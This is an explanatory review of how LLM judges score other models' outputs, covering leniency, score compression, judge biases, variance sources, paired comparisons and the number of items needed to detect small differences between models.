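# Lenient, narrow-range scores from LLM judges and the power to detect differences between models

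## What does it take to compare two models with an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model that applies written criteria to the outputs of other language models and returns a score or a preference. Developers use one when a task has no single right answer that a program could look up, such as writing a summary, giving advice or holding a long conversation. Average scores then determine which model ranks first on a leaderboard and which methods count as progress, often by small margins. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a typical case in which researchers declare a method better because it scores 7.4 rather than 7.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions.

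### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a firm uses model A to answer customers' letters and wants to know whether model B would do it better. The firm collects a few hundred letters as prompts and has both models answer each one. An *item* is a prompt together with one model's answer. The firm also writes a *rubric*, which sets out the criteria for a good answer and what each score means. For example, 5 might mean a correct and complete reply, 3 a usable reply with a gap in it, and 1 a reply that would make matters worse. The judge receives the prompt, the rubric and one answer, and returns a score. The firm then averages each model's scores and subtracts one average from the other.

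*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how people use LLM judges for summarisation, safety work and data labelling. In the workflow it describes, people try out several judge models, prompts and settings, then choose one combination to score everything. The final number therefore depends on many choices that readers may never see.

In *pointwise* scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time, and a model's result is its average score. In *pairwise* scoring, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie, and the result is a win rate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between them. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added (ten models make 45 pairs), while pointwise scoring needs only one score per answer. But a pointwise judge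 may miss subtle differences between two answers, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison can also give different results on the same answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers, 50 times in each format. The pointwise scores averaged 9.3 out of 10 for one side of the pairs and 9.4 for the other, and showed no significant difference. The same judges still picked winners when they had to choose, though on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority. Yagubyan used small, older judges and deliberately chose closely matched answers, but a pairwise winner is still weak evidence of a real gap in quality if the judge would have picked the other answer on a second try.

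### Why judges took over from people

For open-ended answers, the alternative to an LLM judge is human raters, who are slow and expensive. An oncologist's time for labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) estimates that a thousand evaluations cost roughly $1,000 or more and take days with human raters, but cost $10 to $50 and take hours with an LLM judge.

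Besides being cheap, LLM judges had to agree with people. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4, a leading model at the time, with human experts on MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched an expert's in 85% of cases, while two experts matched each other in 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-4 therefore agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did, which is a modest standard given how often the experts disagreed.

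Researchers working on text generation adopted LLM judges quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Since 2020, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge against human judgments.

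### Six letters and two models

Here are invented scores for six of the firm's letters, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Letter | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Refund request | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Change of address | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Threat of legal action | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Faulty charger | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Letter of thanks | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4.17** | **4.50** | **+0.33** |

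Model B is ahead by a third of a point on these six letters, but the firm wants to know how the models will do on future letters, of which these six are a sample. A different six could have given a different average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases the statistics of model testing on this idea. It treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, imaginary stock of questions, and the goal is to estimate the average score over the whole stock.

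The *standard error* measures the typical size of that wobble. For an average, it equals *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how far single scores typically lie from their mean. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many items.

A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the firm repeated the exercise many times with new letters, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. When the interval for a difference does not include zero, statisticians call the difference significant.

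Treating the table's columns for A and B as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.59 for the difference and an interval from −0.82 to 1.48. But both models answered the same letters, and the threat of legal action was hard for both. A *paired comparison* uses only the last column, so whatever makes a letter equally hard for both models drops out. The standard error falls to 0.33 and the interval narrows to between −0.32 and 0.99. (With only six items, 1.96 is too small a multiplier, so both intervals are too narrow.) Pairing needs no extra data, and Miller recommends it wherever two models have answered the same questions. It helps to the extent that the same questions are easy or hard for both models.

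Zero still lies well inside the interval, so the six letters establish neither that B is better nor that the models are equally good. A test like this can report a difference where none exists, which is called a *false positive*. The 95% rule lets that happen in about 5% of comparisons between equally good models. The test can also miss a difference that does exist, which is called a *false negative*.

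*Power* is the probability that a test reports a significant difference when a difference of a stated size exists. Suppose B really is a third of a point better and the standard error is also a third of a point, as here. The interval would then exclude zero in only about 17% of repetitions, so the firm would usually get an inconclusive result despite a fairly large improvement. Planners commonly ask for a power of 80%, and a simple formula gives the number of items needed to reach it.

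### What makes a score vary

The calculation above attributes all the variation in scores to the choice of letters. Scores in a judged test can vary for at least four reasons, and adding items reduces the variation from only some of them.

The first reason is that items differ: some prompts are harder than others, and some happen to suit one model. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured each source of variance separately, using five models that both answered the questions and judged one another's answers. On MT-Bench, the variance (the squared standard deviation) between questions was 1.53 for the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, and 0.39 for those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. This part of the uncertainty, measured as variance, shrinks in proportion to the number of items.

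The model's own output also adds variance, because language models choose their words partly by chance and the same model can write a good reply on one occasion and a mediocre one on the next. In the MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, this added a variance of 0.27 for Qwen and essentially nothing for Claude. Averaging over more items reduces the effect, and so does averaging several answers to each prompt, up to a point. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Further answers can bring the total cut to at most two thirds, because the variation between questions remains.

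The judge's output is also partly random, so the same judge can give the same answer a 4 and then a 5. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reran GPT-4.1 as a pairwise judge on 500 fixed pairs of answers, with the same instructions and the setting that controls randomness set to zero. The outcome (a win for one side or the other, or a tie) still changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point in 100. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled. Pointwise averages can also stay stable when some individual scores change. *ListQA* (2026) had a judge score 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got an identical score every time, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017. This kind of noise is a concern when relying on single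 verdicts, such as flagging one dangerous answer, but has little effect on an average over hundreds of items.

Unlike random noise, a judge's consistent biases recur on every item, so adding items does not average them out. Zheng and colleagues found judges that favoured whichever answer came first, and judges that preferred longer answers even when the extra length added no information. They also suspected, but could not confirm, that some judges favour their own writing. Rerunning the same judge does not help either. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade student essays repeatedly and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased number". These biases can also be large relative to the noise. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges' scores for the same answer lay two to four times as far apart as one judge's scores over ten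 reruns.

Zhu and colleagues put all this into one expression. For a test with *n* items, *m* answers per item and *K* judges who each score everything, the variance of a model's average score is

item variance/*n* + output variance/(*nm*) + residual variance/(*nmK*) + a term for the judges' habits.

The residual covers the judge's randomness and quirks specific to particular items. Every term except the last has *n* in the denominator. The last term depends on the number of judges used, the number of candidate judges, and how much the candidates differ, so adding items doesn't reduce it.

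If a judge adds half a point to every answer, the comparison is unaffected because the half point cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. A judge's habits distort the comparison when they favour one model over another, which statisticians call a *system-by-judge interaction*. Zhu and colleagues report an example from MindEval, a test of 50 simulated therapy sessions scored from 1 to 5. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 by 4.67 to 4.51. With Gemini 3 Flash, it won by 4.72 to 3.95, but with Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-5.2 won by 4.04 to 3.86. Using more sessions would estimate each gap more precisely but would not bring the three judges into agreement.

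### Lenient scores and compressed scores

*Leniency* is a judge's systematic tendency to score higher than a reference such as human raters; *severity* is the tendency to score lower. *Compression* is the use of only a small part of the scale, so that answers of different quality get similar or equal scores. It is easy to run the two together, since a judge that hands out nothing except 4s and 5s may well have both faults. They are separate properties all the same. Suppose human raters give four answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two judges score the same answers:

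- Judge X: 2, 3, 4, 5
- Judge Y: 2, 2, 3, 3

Judge X is lenient by a full point on every answer but preserves the differences between them. Judge Y's average matches the human average of 2.5, so it is neither lenient nor severe, but it gives the first and second answers the same score and does the same with the third and fourth. A judge that returned 4, 5, 5 and 5 would be both lenient and compressed. Its three scores of 5 show a *ceiling effect*, which is compression at the top of the scale.

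Leniency needs a slightly different definition for a judge that only answers yes or no. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, define it as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer rather than failing a right one. Two judges can make equally few errors and still differ completely in leniency, so high accuracy does not show how lenient a judge is.

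### A gap of a tenth of a point

Whether a gap such as 4.6 against 4.7 is evidence of a real difference depends on the number of items and on how the judge scores them. Suppose the item-by-item differences between the two models have a standard deviation of 0.6. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the mean paired difference runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the two models may be equally good. With 1,000 items, it runs from 0.06 to 0.14, and luck in the choice of items is no longer a plausible explanation. Both intervals assume that the judge's scores reflect quality accurately. If the judge gives nearly everything a 5, a much larger difference in quality may appear as only 0.1 points. If the judge favors the second model's style, that bias may account for the whole gap, and scoring the extra 900 items would not reveal it.

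## How lenient and how narrow are judge scores in practice?

Many LLM judges bunch their scores near the top of the scale, but others spread them widely or cluster them in the middle. On essay grading, nearly all the judges tested score lower than people do. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the judge model, the task and the answers being scored.

### Crowding at the top

*ConVAWG* (2026) presents a system that writes synthetic conversations about violence against women and girls, and compares it with eight others. Four judges rated the conversations from 1 to 5. Of their 171,155 ratings, 57.5% were a 5 and 89.3% were at least a 4. Ratings this concentrated can still show differences between systems, here in the share of 5s. On a criterion called humanlikeness, 50.7% of the new system's conversations got a 5, against 41.4% for GPT-5.2 with a direct prompt and 27.1% for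 DeepSeek-V4. The ratings fall mostly in a narrow range, but whether they are also lenient depends on how good the conversations were.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, examined score compression across twelve open-weight judges. Each judge scored a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, rating every answer separately, ten times. On a 10-point scale, the preferred answers usually got more than 8, and two of the strongest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The high scores for rejected answers are weaker evidence of leniency than they appear, because an answer may deserve a 7 and still be rejected in favor of a better one.

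The ties are more telling. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each judge's scores agreed with GPT-4's preference between the two answers, first treating a tie as a failure and then as a success. The gap between the two figures is the share of ties. On a 5-point scale a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.1% and 92.6%, so it gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. No other judge had fewer ties on that scale, and InternLM2.5 20B tied 69% of the time. (All twelve tied less often on the 10-point scale.)

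In the same figures, when the Llama model didn't tie a pair, it agreed with GPT-4 in about 87% of cases, so its main fault was giving too many ties. InternLM agreed with GPT-4 in only about 55% of the pairs it separated, hardly better than chance. Two judges with many ties can therefore have different problems. The Llama model is a decent judge on too coarse a scale, while InternLM can barely tell which answer is better. GPT-4 is also a judge, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

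A set of mathematics solutions already checked for correctness gives a cleaner test. For *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research-level problems from university mathematicians, with nine model-written solutions to each, four correct and five wrong. Four judges scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without an answer key. The two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale. The two Qwen3 models were lenient as well as compressed in their scoring. They put most of their scores close to 10, although more than half of the model-written solutions were wrong and the rubric reserved a 10 for a completely correct and rigorous solution.

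The bunched scores still ranked the solutions almost as well. Son and colleagues measured how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one for the same problem, counting ties as half. The rate was 69.5% for the larger Qwen3 judge and 71.4% for the larger GPT-OSS judge, where guessing would give 50%. Each judge scored every solution 64 times, and averaging those scores probably helped, because a single score often cannot separate a solution that gets mostly 10s from one that gets a mixture of 9s and 10s.

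### Empty categories at the bottom

A judge can also leave part of the scale almost unused even when its instructions say exactly how to use it. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of every chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prompt defined the five scores as fifths of the group, so a 1 meant "among the worst 20%". About 20% of the executives therefore belong in each category, but the model put only 0.2% in the lowest. When it rated five executives at a time, the figure rose only to 0.8%.

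The prompt contained little more than the names of the executive and the company, so the model had no work to judge. Rilke and Sliwka also ran a version with much better information. Online workers had transcribed hard-to-read images, and the model was given the number of images a worker got right on one of ten pages, along with the average and standard deviation for all workers. It again rated people one at a time, sorting them into fifths.

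| What GPT-5-mini rated | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, by name and company | 0.2% | 3.4% | 49.3% | 33.6% | 13.5% |
| Online workers, from a measured result | 22.3% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 22.3% | 22.3% |

When the model had a measured result and a known distribution, it used the whole scale and was no longer lenient. Its ratings also depended on the wording of the scale. When the categories had ordinary labels such as "Meets Expectations", it put 56.5% of the same workers in the middle category.

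Nearly half of the executives also ended up in the middle category, a form of compression distinct from a ceiling effect. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, notes that several earlier papers found judges avoiding both ends of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports judges that were harsh compared with the reference labels. The labels put 36.3% of ratings at levels 4 and 5, but none of the five Jev judges put more than 9.3% of the ratings for any trait there.

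Judges sometimes give a narrow range of scores because the answers are all good. This happened in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), where judges gave bunched scores to the reference translations and summaries supplied with datasets. When a subset of these judges scored translations and summaries by real systems, every one gave a lower average and a wider spread. A histogram of scores cannot show whether the answers were all good or the judge missed their faults, so showing that a judge compresses its scores requires answers whose quality is known to differ.

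### Mistakes that run one way

To compare the accuracy and leniency of yes/no judges, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models mark 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. They varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning to make 60 configurations, and gave every judge the verified answer. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%.

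The errors behind those similar figures were very different. On 124 items, at least 90% of the configurations agreed on the verdict but a few dissented. All of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors on these items were false acceptances (passing a wrong answer), while none of the errors by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b were.

A judge with average accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 answers. If every error is a false acceptance, the judged model's score is 3.5 percentage points too high, and if every error is a false rejection, it is 3.5 points too low. Two equally accurate judges could therefore give the same answers scores seven points apart. The figures of 0% and 100% should be treated with caution, though. At most six configurations could dissent on any of the 124 items, so configurations averaged no more than about twelve errors each, and the majority verdict on these items was taken as the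 truth. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote all the answers, so Gemini Flash may have favoured a related model rather than being lenient in general.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short science answers so that their correct scores were known in advance. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, and each answer contained a random subset of them. A similar-sounding sentence about something else often replaced a missing element. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each answer against the checklist. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it accepted 10.4% of the absent elements (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, crediting each answer with about half an element too many on average. These rates describe a difficult case, since Zhu deliberately made the answers hard to mark after judges from the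 same family made almost no errors on an easier version.

One-sided errors of this kind also compress the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for a yes/no judge. Let *θ* be the true share of correct answers (or present elements). The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct ones it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect ones it rejects. The share it accepts overall is then, on average,

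*θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

With Zhu's figures this comes to 0.104 + 0.895*θ*. An answer with two of the ten elements would get about 2.8, and one with nine would get about 9.1. The weak answer gains more because it has more missing elements for the judge to accept by mistake, and a true gap of seven elements shrinks to 6.3. (This assumes that errors fall evenly, which they did not. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.)

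The shrinkage can be much worse. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback that models had written about 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At rates of exactly 96% and 25%, a model whose feedback is valid half the time would score 85.5% and one whose feedback is valid 70% of the time would score 89.7%, so a 20-point gap would shrink to about four points.

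The formula also implies that the same judge can look lenient with a weak model and severe with a strong one. If a judge sometimes rejects correct answers, it reports too low a figure for any model whose true accuracy is above a certain level. In the worked example of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, that level is 75%.

### Judges harsher than people

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reported a tendency towards leniency among thirteen LLM judges marking trivia answers. But the judges whose verdicts were closest to those of humans rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, and the models are now long out of date.

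The largest piece of evidence against a general rule is the essay study by Sunkavalli. Its twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Only one judge scored higher than the human reference on average. The other eleven were harsher, and the gap between the most lenient and the most severe was 219 points. Five of the twelve show the pattern:

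| Judge | Average gap from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nothing is known about who the markers were. They may have been generous, which would move the zero point but not the 219-point spread. Sunkavalli also had a second set with a better reference, made up of 1,400 American school essays, each scored by two trained raters. Eleven judges marked these essays, and every judge was harsher than the trained raters in all four groups of essays, by 12% to 31% of the score range on average. The two raters differed by about 1% or less. Paraphrasing the English rubric changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe quite a lot,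 so their exact ranking in this set means little.

Sorting essays by their human scores can make judges' scores look compressed when they aren't, as Sunkavalli's data illustrate. On the Brazilian essays, the judges gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Some of that gap is expected from *regression to the mean*. Human scores contain errors, and an essay that a marker has underrated is more likely to end up in the weakest group, so any second score, human or model, would tend to be higher. The American essays had two raters, so Sunkavalli could sort by one rater's score and compare the judges with the other. Compression then remained in two of the four groups, vanished in one and reversed in the last, where the judges spread the essays further apart than the second rater did.

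On simpler tasks, judges' scores can come very close to people's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also collected ratings from 1 to 7 for the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, with 10 to 15 people rating each sentence. Across 240 combinations of task, judge, scale and prompt, the judge's average differed from the human average by 0.11 points, and by 0.76 in the worst combination. Gaps on single sentences can be larger, and came to 0.37 points for sentiment. These results show no sign of a general tendency to score too high. Whether a judge scored too high or too low depended mainly on which model was judging.

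The same model can be lenient on one task and stricter than people on another. GPT-5-mini tended not to rank chief executives near the bottom, but in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) it scored its own reports on sentencing bias 0.05 lower overall than human evaluators did. For how well the reports handled the limits of their data, it gave 0.75 and the human evaluators gave 0.94.

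Leniency does appear in other studies. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reviews clinical studies in which AI scorers gave higher marks than human ones. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed LLM judges and people on one scale of severity for rating hate speech, and found every model less severe than the median person. Less severe raters give higher scores in its equation, and a higher score here means a more hateful comment, so a judge can be lenient in the statistical sense while being harsh on the text. Models from the same company differed widely.

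Stronger models may be stricter judges, but the evidence is thin. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve models judged one another, and those that ranked higher tended to give lower scores (a correlation of −0.685). Twelve models is a small sample, and the result does not show that the stricter judges were more accurate.

### Why correlation cannot reveal severity

In the table of essay judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation with the human scores, 0.53, although one is 149 points harsher than the other. The correlations for all twelve judges are between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by its correlation would not see the difference in harshness.

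The reason is in the definition. Write *h* for the human score of an essay, *j* for the judge's score, and *h̄* and *j̄* for their averages over all essays. The correlation is

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*j* − *j̄*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*j* − *j̄*)²].

The correlation *r* uses only the distance of each judge score from the judge's own average. If a judge takes 100 points off every essay, its average also falls by 100, so the distances and *r* stay the same. Rank correlations can't detect the shift either, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

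Compression often leaves *r* unchanged too. If a judge halves every distance from its average, the top and bottom of the fraction both halve. If people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a judge that returns 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 still has a correlation of 1 with them. Rounding the judge's scores to whole numbers gives 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the two ties lower the correlation to 0.89. Zhu's checklist judge had a correlation of 0.921 with the truth even though almost all its errors were in one direction.

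Severity can be measured much more simply, by subtracting the average reference score from the judge's average score on the same answers. Compression can be measured by comparing average scores for answers known to be of low and high quality, as long as the scores used to sort answers into those groups are not also used in the comparison.

### Proposed causes

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges give generous scores when they have no reference answer, because most answers look strong on their own. They did not test this, but other results give it some support. Zheng and colleagues' judge failed in 14 of 20 trials on ten mathematics questions with an ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. GPT-5-mini's leniency also disappeared once it had a measured result and information on how everyone else had done.

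A missing reference can't be the whole explanation, though. The Qwen3 and GPT-OSS judges marked the same mathematics solutions without an answer key, and only the Qwen3 judges bunched their scores near 10. A reference also doesn't guarantee balanced errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the verified answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a detailed checklist, yet both made more false acceptances than false rejections. A reference probably reduces errors without determining whether the remaining ones are lenient or harsh.

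Another suggested explanation for leniency is the training that makes chat models helpful and agreeable. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) attributes a ceiling effect to this training. When models rated their own confidence on a task, 37.3% of the ratings were 10 out of 10, whereas only 6.0% of their ratings of the effort required were at the favourable end of the scale. But models may rate someone else's work differently from how they rate themselves. *Beyond Consensus* calls the habit of passing invalid feedback "agreeableness bias", but the term describes the pattern without explaining its cause. A direct test would compare a model's scores for the same answers before and after this training. The essay results count against the idea as a general explanation, because eleven of the twelve judges were harsh, although all twelve were commercial or openly released chat models that had presumably been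 through such training.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the leniency may come from the text models learn from. People rarely write damning assessments of business leaders, and managers rarely give their staff the lowest marks. In the ten sets of company ratings they collected, the bottom two of five categories never held more than 9% of employees. A model trained on such text might well produce similar ratings. The resemblance is striking, but it comes from one model. The executives' ratings also have a simpler explanation, since someone who knows only a name and a company has little reason to put anyone in the bottom fifth.

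Written reasoning may also narrow the distribution of probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible scores for a single answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this spread on a scale from 1 to 9. With GPT-4o as the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.8 points when it gave a score straight away and 0.3 points when it first wrote a short explanation. The narrower distribution left less information to use when averaging over the possible scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the accuracy of this average in picking the better of two answers fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, but for GPT-4o it hardly changed (88.0% and 87.4%).

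That is good evidence that reasoning makes a judge commit to one score, but weak evidence that it pushes the scores of different answers together, because a judge can be certain of a 2 for one answer and a 9 for the next. The models are also old. With the newer judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, switching between low and medium reasoning effort didn't meaningfully change accuracy or leniency, while switching to another model changed leniency by 23 percentage points on average.

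## How small a difference can a given number of items detect?

In the example of the firm and its two models, six letters would usually be too few to detect an improvement of a third of a point. The firm can calculate beforehand how many letters it needs or, if the number is fixed, the smallest improvement it can detect.

### From the standard error to the minimum detectable effect

The standard error of a paired comparison is SD/√*n*, where SD is the standard deviation of the per-item differences and *n* is the number of items. The *smallest significant difference* is an observed difference 1.96 standard errors from zero, the threshold for significance.

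If the true difference is that size, the test detects it only about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For 80% power, the true difference has to be large enough for four in five observed differences to clear the threshold. Four fifths of a normal distribution lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so the extra distance is 0.84 standard errors. Adding the two distances gives the *minimum detectable effect* (MDE), the smallest true difference that a test detects with 80% power:

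MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD/√*n* = 2.80 × SD/√*n*.

The 1.96 holds false positives at 5% and the 0.84 holds false negatives at 20%. (For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.) Solving for the number of items gives

*n* = (2.80 × SD/MDE)².

As with the standard error, halving the MDE takes four times as many items. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 and the differences have an SD of 1.0:

| Items | Smallest significant difference | MDE | Power if the true difference is 0.1 |
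|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 784 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 89% |

The firm's six letters had an SD of 0.82, so it would take about 47 letters to detect a difference of a third of a point with 80% power. MT-Bench has 80 questions, which is enough to detect a gap of 0.2 on its ten-point scale only if the SD of the differences is 0.64 or less. For the SD to be that low, the two models would have to get nearly the same score on most questions.

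The SD usually has to come from a pilot run. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises adding a margin to the result, because a small or unrepresentative pilot can understate the variation. Six letters are certainly too few to estimate the SD. The formula also leaves out any consistent bias a judge has toward one model.

### Right-or-wrong scores

When every item scores 0 or 1, the per-item difference is zero wherever the models agree. If they disagree on a share *d* of the items and the gap between their mean scores is small, the SD of the differences is close to √*d* and the MDE is about 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*). The MDE therefore depends on which two models are compared as well as on the number of items.

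*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found that adding evidence to the prompt changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of video questions, while choosing different frames changed it more often. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from added evidence was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection.

In *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language test of how well systems route requests, the five best systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the 322 items, or about twelve items. *PolyRoute* reports that the MDE among these systems, at a stricter 1% error rate, is also 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between any two of them (2.8 points). To reach that MDE, one system would have to win practically every item on which the two differed. Each language has only about 26 items, and *PolyRoute* does not rank systems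 by language.

### What pairing saves

How much pairing reduces the number of items needed depends on the correlation between the two models' scores. If each model's scores have standard deviation (SD) *s* and the correlation is *r*, the SD of the differences is *s*√(2(1 − *r*)). An unpaired analysis in effect sets *r* to zero, which gives 1.41*s*. If *r* is 0.5, the SD falls to *s*, and a paired analysis can detect the same difference with half as many items.

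Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the number of items required by paired and unpaired calculations for 40 comparisons between small open-weight models on four public tests. The unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 times.

Kotawala also found that common power calculators are easy to misuse for paired comparisons. Many return the number of items for each of two separate groups, and multiplying that number by (1 − *r*) to allow for pairing gives only half the items needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, three of five formulas and tools gave 515 items when used this way, but the correct number is 1,028.

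Pairing is valid only if both models are given the same item under the same conditions. Jarmak describes an experiment in which one system received a modified code repository and the other received the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed even though they had the same labels.

### Several answers to each item

Miller's version of the formula, written for language models in 2024, splits the variance of the differences into parts:

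*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>)/MDE².

*σ*<sub>A</sub>² and *σ*<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of each model's scores on repeated answers to the same item, averaged across items. *K*<sub>A</sub> and *K*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of answers each model gives per item. *ω*² is the variation that would remain no matter how many times both models answered each item, because some items suit model A better and others suit model B. When each model answers each item once, the three terms add up to the SD squared.

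In Miller's worked example there are 198 right-or-wrong items, *ω*² is 1/9 and both *σ*² terms are 1/6. Ten answers per item instead of one cut the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further answers bring little, because even an unlimited number would leave an MDE of 6.6 points. Only more items, or items on which the models differ more uniformly, can reduce that remainder. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but that correlation gives 1/12. With 1/12 both MDEs come out slightly lower.)

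Repeating items also takes more answers than adding new ones to reach the same precision. The ten-answer design needs 1,980 answers from each model, while about 610 items with one answer each would give the same MDE. Repeated answers make the most sense when items are scarce, for instance because experts have to write them.

How much repetition helps in practice depends on how random the answers are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after pairing, randomness in the answers usually exceeded variation between items. For typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these smallest significant differences:

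| Analysis | One answer per problem | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

The corresponding MDEs are about 40% larger. Wang's data all come from tests scored right or wrong, and judge scores may behave differently. Generating repeated answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, for instance, would have wasted money because randomness in the answers added almost no variance.

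Miller advises against trying to remove this noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For example, a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal setting, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between answers to the same question averages 1/6. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, but asking each question repeatedly can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature also means testing the model at a different setting from the one people will use.

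### Related items

The formulas assume that items are independent. Ten questions about one passage, or five paraphrases of one request, carry less information than the same number of separate items, because a model that misreads the passage may fail all ten questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Those questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by 10%.

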